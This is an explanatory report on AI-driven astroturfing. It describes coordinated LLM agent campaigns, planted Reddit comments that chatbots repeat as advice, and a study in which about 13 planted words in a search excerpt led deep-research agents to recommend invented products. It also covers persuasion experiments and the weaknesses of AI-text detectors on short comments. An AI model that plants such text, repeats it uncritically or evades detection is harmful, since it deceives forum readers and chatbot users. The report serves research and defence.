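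A model can write all the voices in a thread from a single prompt, but separate agents, each running its own account, would have to coordinate in some other way. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) examined how much direction such agents need. They built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Ten campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

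In the first condition, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which other agents were on their side. In the third, they held a private discussion every five rounds. They received reports on how their posts had performed, each made three recommendations, and another agent turned these into a shared strategy. The researchers ran each condition three times, for 50 rounds each time.

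| What the campaign agents had | Re-shares that went to teammates | Comments that went to teammates | Re-shares per campaign post by ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 82% | 48% | 0.75 |
| The goal and their teammates' names | 96% | 63% | 1.02 |
| The goal, the names and regular discussions | 94% | 65% | 1.19 |

The agents supported one another almost as much when they were told who their teammates were as when they held discussions. One explained that it would re-share a post because several teammates had already engaged with it. But most of the coordination appeared before the agents were told who their teammates were. Each campaign agent had nine teammates among the 49 other agents, so about 18% of its re-shares would have gone to them if it had chosen at random. A common goal and hashtag raised this share to 82%.

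Orlando and colleagues conclude that awareness of teammates was enough to produce the extra coordination, without explicit guidelines. But according to their appendix, the prompt with the teammates' names also added "explicit instructions for coordination", so the names may not account for the whole difference between the first two conditions.

The agents also didn't sound much like independent people. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, their posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the ordinary agents. In the condition where the agents held discussions, they proposed that each member stress a different aspect of the message, yet their posts were the most alike. An operator could write more varied personas, and a newer model might follow them better, but changing only the wording would still leave the accounts expressing the same opinions.

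The results for ordinary users are much weaker evidence, because the same model played them. If Llama readily repeats a hashtag it has seen, the campaign will appear to succeed whether or not people would do the same. The campaign's accounts also made up a fifth of the population, a share that few operators could reach on a busy forum, and the simulation had no moderators. Half of each agent's recommended posts came from accounts it followed and half were chosen at random from the rest, so the experiment did not test whether early votes can push a post up a ranked page.

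Data from real campaigns suggest that coordination does not guarantee reach. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, studied how 49,331 tweets spread during the 2019 British election. Coordinated accounts passed them on to few other users compared with what the same number of accounts could have reached from the best positions in the network. Results varied widely across 19 networks from state-backed campaigns on Twitter, but several campaigns held positions from which a message could spread at least as far as it would from the best-connected accounts. The results for these 19 networks come from simulating a message's spread through records of past retweets, so they measure potential reach rather than persuasion.

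Those positions depend on who retweets whom, and Reddit has no close equivalent. Glenski and Weninger looked for friendships on Reddit and found that more than 99.9% of comments replied to someone the commenter had never answered before. A small audio forum has more regulars who know one another, but on most of Reddit, accounts that supported each other as consistently as the simulated agents did would be very unusual.

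## Planted product advice that chatbots repeat

Chatbots can pass a product recommendation planted on a forum to people who never open the forum and who take it for the chatbot's own advice. When someone asks ChatGPT or Google's AI search which headphones to buy, the software often searches the web and writes an answer from the pages it retrieves, many of which are Reddit threads. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reports that Reddit has licensed its content to OpenAI and Google. According to data in The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?*, AI tools including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini cited Reddit more than any other site in May 2026.

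Marketers call getting a brand into chatbots' answers "answer engine optimisation" or "generative engine optimisation". Much of this is done openly, as when a company rewrites its own website, but some is astroturfing. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* reports that companies used planted Reddit comments to climb Google's rankings in 2024, and that the makers of one tool told customers to think of a Reddit post as an investment because internet users would keep stumbling upon it.

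### From a thread to an answer

Suppose the headphone maker wants chatbots to recommend its new model. An operator first "warms up" an account by posting about unrelated subjects, which keeps spam filters from flagging the account and moderators from becoming suspicious, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers*.

An account then asks a broad question, such as whether expensive headphones are worth the money. Members have strong opinions and answer at length, which makes the thread more likely to turn up in searches. The question also resembles what people type into a chatbot. Most of the replies may be sincere, so real members unknowingly supply the knowledge and disagreement that make the thread look like a good source.

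The brand mention appears among these replies. In a case The Verge describes, a member of a skincare forum asked about an acne spray. Another account replied that it hadn't tried that one but really liked a different company's spray, and gave the concentration of the active ingredient. The account had also praised that company's spray in threads about unrelated products. Some search specialists say such a comment doesn't need a link, because a chatbot can pick up a brand from a mention alone. Moderators used to look for links with tracking tags as one of the signs of planted advice.

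When a user later asks for a recommendation, the chatbot's software turns the question into searches and passes the results to the model as short excerpts or whole pages. An excerpt doesn't include the commenter's other posts. *How Sellers Game Reddit to Control What AI Recommends*, from the blog My Wife Quit Her Job, describes how the blogger asked ChatGPT to recommend an electric toothbrush and got an answer that cited a casual, detailed Reddit thread. The account that wrote the thread had posted only product recommendations, for everything from pillows to dash cams. This is a single anecdote, and the blogger inferred from the posting pattern that the account was paid, but a reader who trusted the answer would have had no reason to look at the account.

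### The r/biohackers case

The subreddit r/biohackers is about supplements, experimental drugs and living longer. In late May 2026, its moderators banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy and confined both subjects to weekly threads. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and the ones biohackers inject range from GLP-1 weight-loss drugs to grey-market muscle-building compounds. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators accused companies selling these products of planting posts for AI search engines to find.

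The moderators had noticed vague, popular questions, such as whether vitamin D was worth the hype, followed by brand mentions that seemed natural. Some of the accounts had long, varied histories, and others belonged to real people whom companies had paid or otherwise rewarded. One moderator told reporters that spotting these posts had become "pattern recognition" and worried about punishing members who meant no harm, according to TechSpot.

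The moderators can reliably report what appeared on their forum, but they had to infer who was behind it. They also did not measure whether chatbots' advice about peptides had changed. There is a market for planted mentions. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* mentions an agency that charges $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 brand mentions, or $25 to $71 each. By the earlier estimate, a checked comment from a long-lived account costs about 14 cents to produce, so the text can account for very little of the price. The rest presumably covers established accounts, knowledge of the forums and the agency's profit.

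The moderators imposed the restriction because they feared that someone would get hurt. They had seen teenagers asking how to grow a few inches taller while vendors promoted products of doubtful origin. They said they had tried many ways of using Reddit's own tools before that. The restriction also affected honest members, including women going through menopause and trans people, who use HRT for well-established reasons.

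A Reddit spokesperson answered that the company combines human review with automated detection and gives moderators tools for flagging likely spam accounts. In a later statement to 404 Media for *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, the company said it would ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human was behind them. This check would not stop the paid human posters whom the moderators had described. Reddit also said that attempts to influence chatbots can backfire when users notice. In July it said its improved detection was catching 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day.

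One of the moderators also told 404 Media about a thread that was hard to act on early because it looked at first like a request for help. A seemingly ordinary user posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses and asked for advice about high cholesterol. After members replied, the user edited the post to add a link to the app, explaining that people kept asking about it. The moderator believed that the app's creators had written the post and used bots for some of the comments.

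### Thirteen words in a search result

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Cornell Tech researchers Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether planting one short passage is enough to change the answers of deep-research agents, which break a question into several web searches and write a report with cited sources. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as dating apps, antivirus software and cancelling a Comcast subscription, to three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

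An advertiser can't predict which searches an agent will make, but differently worded questions on a topic often led to the same pages. Sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17–23% of the URLs the agents retrieved, and more than half of these were on Reddit. One YouTube video came up for 11 different questions comparing products.

The researchers tested this without posting anything online, using software that intercepted the search results. Whenever the results included the user-written page that came up most often for a topic, the software added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the page's excerpt. In one run, the added words praised Sol Azteca, a nonexistent restaurant, in an excerpt from the subreddit r/austinfood. Co-STORM then described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" to a user looking for Mexican food near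 Austin and cited the thread.

| Agent | Runs in which the agent received the planted words | Reports naming the invented product, when it had received them | Reports naming it, out of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The 38–51% range in the paper's summary covers only the runs where the search returned the altered page. Someone who asks a question doesn't know whether the search returned that page, so the lower range of 22–37% better measures the risk in these tests.

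Slightly longer passages could be much more effective. On questions about cancelling Comcast, Co-STORM named the invented product in 15% of reports exposed to 8 planted words, 72% of those exposed to 13, and all of those exposed to 21. Results also varied by subject. Among reports exposed to a recommendation for an invented roadside assistance company, Co-STORM repeated it in 67% and STORM in 100%. For an invented cryptocurrency, the rates were 30% and 0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models gave less weight to recommendations for an unknown cryptocurrency, though each topic had only a small number of questions.

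Triedman told 404 Media that the models tend to treat text that resembles the question as accurate. A comment that repeats the words of a likely question can therefore influence a model more than it influences a person, who may wonder why anyone would write "best dating apps for divorced men over 50" in a casual reply. Zhang added that the agents gave a random Reddit comment almost as much weight as an article on a government website.

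The excerpts made the attack easier than it would be in practice. They were only about 25 words long, so the planted text made them half as long again, and the simulation always included it. A real search engine might not excerpt a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. In another test, the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 promotional words at the end, and altered three pages per topic instead of one. The invented product then appeared in 18–31% of all reports, even though the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. The attack can therefore work without the search engine excerpting the planted text, but this version required more text and more pages.

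After moderators reported real attempts on health forums, the researchers added a test with 460 questions adapted from posts in communities such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides. Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. These questions were more varied than those in the main experiment, so the altered pages came up less often.

The researchers did not test the attack on any commercial system, because they would have had to publish false advice on the live web, although 404 Media presented the findings as applying to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Instead, they counted which sources two commercial agents cited for the same 176 questions. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. Gemini therefore looks more exposed, although an agent can also draw on a page it doesn't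 cite. The simulation also left out moderators, who might remove a planted comment before a search engine indexed it.

An AI company could exclude forums entirely. When the researchers did this with Co-STORM, an automated grader's average score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But the scores mostly measured how well the model put its material together, and they may not have reflected the value of users' first-hand experience with a product. Filtering out only the planted text is harder. A common method removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but the planted passages were more fluent than real comments, so the filter would have removed the real comments first.

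### Results on live chatbots

*Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes how a marketing-analytics firm tried something similar on live systems. The firm created four subreddits, filled them with 240 posts and used bots to supply comments and votes. Within 60 days, by the firm's count, AI tools were citing these subreddits often enough to place them sixth in a comparison with 126 established ones. The firm sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, so it benefits if companies believe they can gain this visibility quickly. Its article also gives two citation totals, 474 and 3,740, without explaining the difference. The result is still useful evidence that chatbots will cite manufactured discussions, but it doesn't show how many users saw the answers or bought anything.

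Reddit banned all four subreddits around 22 June 2026 for manipulating content. The citations then declined gradually and stopped only after 8 August, nearly seven weeks later. Deleting a thread protects the forum's readers at once, but chatbots may keep citing it for a while.

By then, ChatGPT was citing Reddit much less overall. According to Tousseyn, Reddit's share of its US citations fell in two steps in August, from 4.01% to 0.44%. 久遠 (2026), in *ChatGPTのReddit引用が急落 GEO時代もプラットフォーム依存は禁物*, reports another tracking company's data, which show a drop of 86.4%, to 0.52%, and a gentler decline in Google's AI results. Tousseyn links the fall to a new ChatGPT model, but Southern (2026) argues in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* that the usual explanation does not establish the cause.

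Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name*, found that despite the fall, ChatGPT still searched particular subreddits for some questions, and in one case took six of its eight citations from a single community. An average across all questions may therefore understate the influence of an audio forum on someone asking about headphones. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports that major publishers lost ChatGPT citations too, up to 90% of them. An AI company can suddenly destroy or restore the value of a planted thread without announcing any change.

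Some state-linked websites also publish material for AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for chatbots. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 report in *Wired* that chatbots were repeating sanctioned Russian propaganda. A state that runs its own website avoids forum moderators but doesn't benefit from the trust that readers place in forum members.

### Paid posters and fans

Even an unusual pattern of recommendations rarely proves that anyone paid for them. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, looked for signs of paid posting in 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. Vijeh used a small language-processing model to identify the brands in each comment, and focused on threads in which someone asked what to buy and on the 987 accounts with at least ten comments. Vijeh scored these accounts by how often they named a brand,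 with extra weight for naming the same one repeatedly, and selected the top 5%, or 49 accounts.

Vijeh shuffled the authors' names among the brand mentions 1,000 times to estimate how many the 49 accounts would have written by chance. The estimate was 7.9% of the 1,471 mentions in buying threads, but the accounts wrote 11.3%, about 50 more than expected. For one brand of chef's knife, the top 5% wrote 31% of the mentions, compared with an expected 8%. The result for all brands is more reliable, because singling out one brand among many can exaggerate a gap.

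The gap would have been easy to miss with less data. Vijeh's first dataset contained only 21,673 comments because the software had collected threads before most of the replies arrived, and the same test found no gap. A moderator who reads a few dozen threads sees far fewer comments than that.

Vijeh had decided beforehand that hired accounts would probably be young or have little history, post mostly about knives and keep naming one brand. But the suspicious accounts had histories that went back 4.5 years and spread over 66 subreddits, much like those of a comparison group, so they were unlikely to be a batch of cheap new accounts. This doesn't rule out payment, because sellers prepare accounts to look ordinary and a company can also pay a hobbyist who has been posting for years. A devoted fan would leave the same traces. Vijeh concludes that public data can show that recommendations are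 concentrated among a few accounts, but not why.

Undisclosed marketing differs from enthusiasm because the poster has a hidden connection to the seller, which is also what rules on fake endorsements target. An employee of a knife maker who recommends its knives in every thread without mentioning the job is astroturfing, even if every word is sincere, while someone with no tie to the company who does the same may be tiresome but is not deceiving anyone.

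Moderators can't see that connection, so they look for signs of it in the writing. A moderator of the weight-loss forum r/loseit told The Verge that ordinary members talk loosely about a new smartwatch and may not name the brand, while marketers use exact product names and stay positive. Exact names are a weaker sign among knife collectors, who routinely give the maker, the model and the type of steel.

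On the music forum r/indieheads, moderators found four accounts that had posted only about artists on particular record labels. They contacted one of the labels and then set up a verification scheme that lets labels promote their artists under their own names. Dozens of labels have joined.

Covert promotion can also cast suspicion on companies that don't do it. Maya Adivi, a moderator of r/SkincareAddiction, told The Verge that lesser-known brands were often the worst offenders, which had made Adivi warier of small brands in general. The forum now automatically holds posts that mention certain suspected brands until a moderator reviews them. A real customer who likes one of those products has to wait for approval to post about it, and a competitor could in principle get a brand onto the list by planting clumsy praise for it.

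## What campaigns do to opinions and trust

A campaign's posts can reach many people, change what readers believe, change what readers think other people believe, or make members doubt that the others are real. These effects are easy to confuse, but one does not imply the others. A thousand people may scroll past a planted comment about headphones without changing their minds, and a clumsy campaign that persuades nobody can still leave members accusing one another of being bots.

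Reach is the easiest to study, because investigators can count views and see who repeated a story.

### How far campaigns spread

OpenAI rates many of the influence operations it exposes on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020. *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations by how many platforms and communities they have spread through and who has amplified them.

| Category | What has happened |
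|---|---|
| 1 | The operation has spread in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It has spread in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
| 3 | It has spread in several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media have amplified it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people have amplified it |
| 6 | It has triggered a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

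Investigators can apply the Breakout Scale as soon as posts appear, using evidence that others can check. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* says that it lets analysts gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. A high rating therefore doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, none of the first five operations the company rated scored above 2. Ratings for the cases it published in 2026 vary much more widely. The two Iranian ratings below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

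| Campaign | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts about US tariffs and technology | 1 | One platform, little or no engagement |
| Iranian social media comments | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |
| International Burke Institute | Low 3 | Small official accounts, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers |
| Russian network Rybar | High 3 | Accounts with large followings, no pickup by mainstream news |
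| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Low 4 | Articles on regional news sites |
| Russian commentary on African politics | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
| Iranian articles under invented names | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Dark Clark | 5 | Public reaction from a member of the European Parliament |

OpenAI reported on the tariff campaign and the campaign against American data centres together. It did not rate the data-centre campaign separately, but found no evidence that the campaign had meaningfully spread beyond the operators' own activity.

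A campaign can get a higher rating than one with a much larger audience. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, whereas typical Facebook posts from the Argentinian campaign received fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI rated the Argentinian campaign higher because news sites had published some of its articles. The campaign about African politics also reached news sites despite a small following. Its most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, but several sites ran commentary by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that Godsin exists.

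The Iranian operation offers the fairest comparison because the same operators posted comments and placed articles. Antoniuk reports that their batches of comments attracted little attention, while one outlet that published their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Only a few of those followers may have read the articles, so the figure is an upper limit on the potential audience. According to NPR, another outlet was the community section of the American political site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and post without prior review by staff. An article there is therefore closer to a forum post than to a newspaper column.

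Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI looked at 30 exposed operations and concluded that those placing material in real media tend to reach further than those relying on fake social media accounts. Part of this result is built into the Breakout Scale, because a story enters Category 4 when mainstream media amplify it. But view counts also support the conclusion. In the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the most popular of the videos OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had four views.

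### The operation that spread furthest

Generated text played a small part in the events that earned Dark Clark its Category 5 rating. By their own account, the operators emailed schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Ukrainians admire and many Poles associate with the murder of Polish civilians in the Second World War. Lautman says that, according to the operators' reports, some schools complied and sent back photographs.

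A Peruvian outlet confirmed that at least one event took place, and the story reached the Polish press. NPR reports that a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

The forged email worked because it led a school in Lima to hold a real event. A journalist who checked would have found that the event took place, and might never have asked who ordered it. The operators also did not have to build an audience, since the newspapers and the politician already had one. A generated comment saying that Peruvian schools were celebrating Bandera would have had no real event behind it and no existing audience.

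The operators used AI for some of their fakes, but these made up a minority of the work. Their success is good evidence that deceiving an institution can spread a story further than posting comments, but it shows little about what AI added. It is also a single case, and the operators could pay researchers on another continent. A team with that much money and patience might have outperformed an ordinary comment campaign by any method.

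OpenAI rates its own cases, and Nimmo later joined the company as an investigator. The company could gain from a low rating, which suggests that its products do little harm, or from a high one, which makes a ban look more important. It was also a target in the tariff case, where connected accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. Outsiders can check the main facts behind most of the ratings, such as whether a news site ran an article. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI refused to take the Russian operators' own claims of impact at face value, because they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

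Some ratings still depend on judgement. Schools that hold an event on an impostor's orders have arguably taken concrete action, which belongs in Category 6. But OpenAI chose Category 5, apparently because it treated the politician's reaction as the furthest point the story reached.

The Breakout Scale's bigger problem for forums is that it was designed for operations that aim to spread. If the headphone maker convinced every member of one audio forum, the campaign would still be in Category 1 because it reached only one community on one platform. The scale also has no obvious place for planted advice that a chatbot repeats to one customer at a time. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale works poorly for operations that don't need wide exposure, and proposes a framework that also covers conversations between individuals and AI, integration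 into communities, and information held in models. The paper builds on a remark by Anthropic about the commercial service that sought long-term engagement instead of viral posts.

### From views to changed minds

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that analysts can assess influence rigorously only by comparing people's behaviour with what would probably have happened without the campaign. Experiments provide that comparison by randomly assigning people to receive a message or not.

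In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions about 3 points more, on a 100-point scale, than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. These differences were 41% and 52% of the message's effect, so the message must have shifted opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

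Extra training for persuasion raised the models' effect by as much as 51%, and better prompts by as much as 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less, which is consistent with the Zurich result that profiling made no measurable difference. The most persuasive models included many factual claims in their replies, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

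Changing voters' choice of candidate is harder, because most have already made up their minds. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, also from 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that argued for one of the two main presidential candidates in 2024. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland shifted opposing voters by about 10 points.

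A forum comment has much less chance to persuade its reader than the model had in these experiments. Participants were paid to spend several minutes on a political subject. The model could answer each objection, and nobody else in the conversation argued against it. The researchers usually asked for an opinion straight afterwards. Someone scrolling through a thread may read half a comment, see three people contradict it and close the page. Kalla found that eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot barely changed its users' views, which also suggests that results from a single attentive session may not carry over to ordinary use.

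A planted comment's average effect depends on how many readers pay attention to it. As a rough example, suppose that a comment moves an attentive reader by 7 points, as the written messages did, but only one reader in 20 pays that much attention. The average shift across all readers is then 0.35 points. If 40% of that shift lasts a month, 0.14 points remain.

A shift that small would be almost impossible to detect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment would need about 115,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 points, and about 720,000 in each group for a difference of 0.14 points.

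### The 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter

The best study of a real campaign's effect on opinion had a far smaller sample. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the campaign and matched their answers to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to the agency's accounts. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result as 1% of users seeing 70% of the content, which is a different claim. Exposure was heaviest among people who strongly identified as Republicans.

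In the last month before the election, the average respondent could have seen about 4 posts a day from Russian influence accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

The campaign seems to have mostly reached people who already agreed with it and to have had little effect on them. That fits what we would expect from experiments, since the messages were brief and appeared among many others. It is also a good reason to distrust claims that fake accounts swung the election. A study of this size can rule out large effects on the people it covered.

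The study can't rule out a shift of a fraction of a point, and it covered only Twitter. The researchers did not assign exposure at random, so the people they compared also differed in other ways. Schroeder and colleagues say that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, which questions about candidates and turnout would miss. They argue that relying on human staff limited how often the agency could post and how quickly it could test new messages, and that AI can remove those limits. This is a reason to expect larger campaigns, but more posts to the same 1% of users would not have solved the agency's main problem.

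A campaign can reach undecided people more easily on a forum than it could on Twitter in 2016. Twitter users then saw posts mostly through the accounts they followed, so a Russian account that attracted strong partisans kept reaching strong partisans. On Reddit, nearly everyone who opens a thread sees the comment at the top, including people who haven't made up their minds.

How large an effect a campaign needs also depends on its aim. A political campaign has to move many people who have already heard the arguments, while its opponents push back. The headphone maker may need only one reader in a thousand to buy a pair. At about 14 cents for a checked comment, a single sale would pay for hundreds of comments, even though no survey of the forum would detect a change in opinion. So the evidence that political campaigns barely persuade anyone is little reason to trust product advice, where readers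 often have no prior view and are asking strangers for one.

### When several voices agree

Several accounts that agree may persuade readers when a single argument does not, because readers treat agreement among strangers as evidence. Suppose an owner of good headphones has a 60% chance of praising them and an owner of bad ones has a 40% chance. A reader who starts at even odds and sees five independent owners praise a pair should multiply the odds that it is good by (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6, which makes the probability 88%. If one operator wrote all five comments and would have praised any pair, the comments should not change the odds, but a reader who mistakes the operator for five independent owners would still arrive at 88%.

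Experiments suggest that people respond to the number of voices arguing for a position. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents, keeping the arguments constant. Participants who faced a group of agents felt more social pressure and shifted their opinions further towards the agents' position than those who faced one. The sample was small, and participants had to take part in the discussion, whereas a forum member can leave a thread at any time.

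In *The Disconcerting Potential of Online Disinformation* (2021), Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle showed more than 2,000 people news items followed by comments like those pro-Russian astroturfers post. The comments changed readers' opinions and made readers less certain, even when they saw only a few. People wrote the comments, so the effect does not require a language model.

These studies used invented discussions in which the researchers chose the comments participants saw. On a real forum, genuine members can disagree with the fake accounts. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, actors all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and the real participant went along with them much less often when even one person dissented. An honest owner who reports a broken pair may therefore greatly reduce the influence of ten fake accounts, unless they have downvoted the comment until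 it is hidden.

Schroeder and colleagues worry about synthetic consensus on a larger scale. Crowds can make better judgements than experts when their members judge independently. They argue that swarms of AI accounts would destroy that independence while making it look intact. Readers might then repeat the supposed majority view, so that real people end up supplying the consensus. This is plausible, and the vote experiments described earlier show one way the process can start, but nobody has measured this effect for a swarm in an actual community.

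### Suspicion among members

Readers can become distrustful without being deceived. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, two-thirds of Americans had heard of social media bots. Of those, 80% thought bots were mostly used for bad purposes, and only about half were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise one. That confidence is harder to justify now that language models can write bots' posts.

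Even a mild suspicion of astroturfing can destroy most of the value of genuine advice. Suppose the reader in the earlier example, who sees five people praise a pair of headphones, thinks there is a 10% chance that one operator arranged all five comments. Their estimated probability that the headphones are good falls from 88% to about 61%. This caution is reasonable, because five real owners are fairly unlikely to agree, while an operator can produce five favourable comments every time.

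*AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) found a similar loss in an experiment where people rated how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed from their profiles. When participants thought that all the profiles came from people, or all from AI, they trusted the hosts about equally. When they thought the profiles were a mixture, they trusted hosts less if they suspected AI had written the profile. Most forums now resemble the mixture. Anyone whose comments sound like a chatbot's, perhaps because English is their second language and they write formally, may be distrusted because of what others do.

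Political disagreement can also make people suspect that an account is a bot. For *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, published in 2021, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues asked 151 people to judge whether 24 Twitter accounts were human. Participants who knew Twitter well rated accounts with opposing political opinions as more bot-like than accounts they agreed with, whether or not the accounts were automated. On a divided forum, people who hold the minority view are therefore likely to be the ones accused of being bots.

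Calling someone a bot can be a way of arguing. *You are a Bot!*, a large-scale study of such accusations on Twitter by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, found that users mostly made them to deny the other person's humanity, so the accusations were a poor guide to which accounts were automated. The supposed bot invasion of mushroom emojis on Reddit shows that people can make such mistakes on other platforms and when no language models are involved.

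An operator can take advantage of this. Schroeder and colleagues point out that false accusations can discredit genuine users, and that some operators may even welcome the exposure of their own accounts if it leaves others unsure whom to believe. The headphone maker's agitator might accuse a critic of working for a rival. The critic could not easily disprove this, even with a long posting history, because operators buy accounts that have one.

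The evidence that suspicion drives people away is weaker. Schroeder and colleagues say falling trust could push people into private groups or into silence, and could make those who remain rely more on celebrities, verified accounts and professional news, depending on how platforms respond. Moving to a private group could help the people who move, since members who know one another are harder to deceive. But people who rely on a public forum for answers about an illness or a pair of headphones would find fewer knowledgeable members there.

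## Telling whether one account is a machine

Accusations from other members are a poor guide to which accounts are bots. A moderator can instead examine the text of an account's comments, follow its behaviour over months, or reply with a test that a person and a model are likely to answer differently. These methods are harder to use on forum comments than on essays or news articles, because comments are short and members don't have to answer a test.

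### How a detector scores a comment

An AI-text detector scores how much a passage resembles generated text. Some detectors use the fact that a language model, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next word and tends to choose a likely one. After "I plugged the headphones into my", it might give "laptop" a 20% chance and "tractor" almost none. These detectors run a comment through their own language model and check whether the words are more predictable than a person's usually are.

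Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, used a detector of this kind called Fast-DetectGPT. In simplified notation, its formula is

score = (L − E) / √V

L is the sum of the log probabilities of the words in the comment. E and V are the mean and variance that sum would have if the detector's own model had chosen each word. Generated text tends to score higher than human text, and a yes-or-no answer requires choosing a cutoff.

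The formula also shows why short comments are hard to judge. If each generated word adds roughly the same amount to L − E, then L − E grows in proportion to the number of words, while √V grows only with the square root of that number. The gap between typical human and generated scores is therefore half as wide at 50 words as at 200, while the scores vary randomly by about the same amount at both lengths.

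Other detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples. They can pick up habits of style as well as predictable words, but may learn the habits of only a few models. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, trained classifiers on Reddit and Telegram messages paired with a model's imitations of the same users. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random generated text above a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Their best classifier reached 0.97 on new messages from the same collection, but only 0.71 on messages from real Twitter accounts.

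### Accuracy on posts and comments

To test detectors on forum text, Ibrahim and Zaki took real Reddit posts from before ChatGPT and had four models write matching posts and replies. Three of the models were widely used in 2024 and 2025, and the fourth came out in 2026.

| Text | AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT | AUROC of Binoculars, which compares two models |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 0.88–0.97 | 0.90–0.97 |
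| Comments | 0.55–0.79 | 0.70–0.94 |

Both detectors worked well on posts, but Fast-DetectGPT did little better than guessing on comments from some of the models. The researchers also excluded the hardest cases, texts shorter than 200 characters. Only about 27% of the comments they sampled from hobby communities were long enough to score, so a detector like this might not be useful for most comments on a headphone forum.

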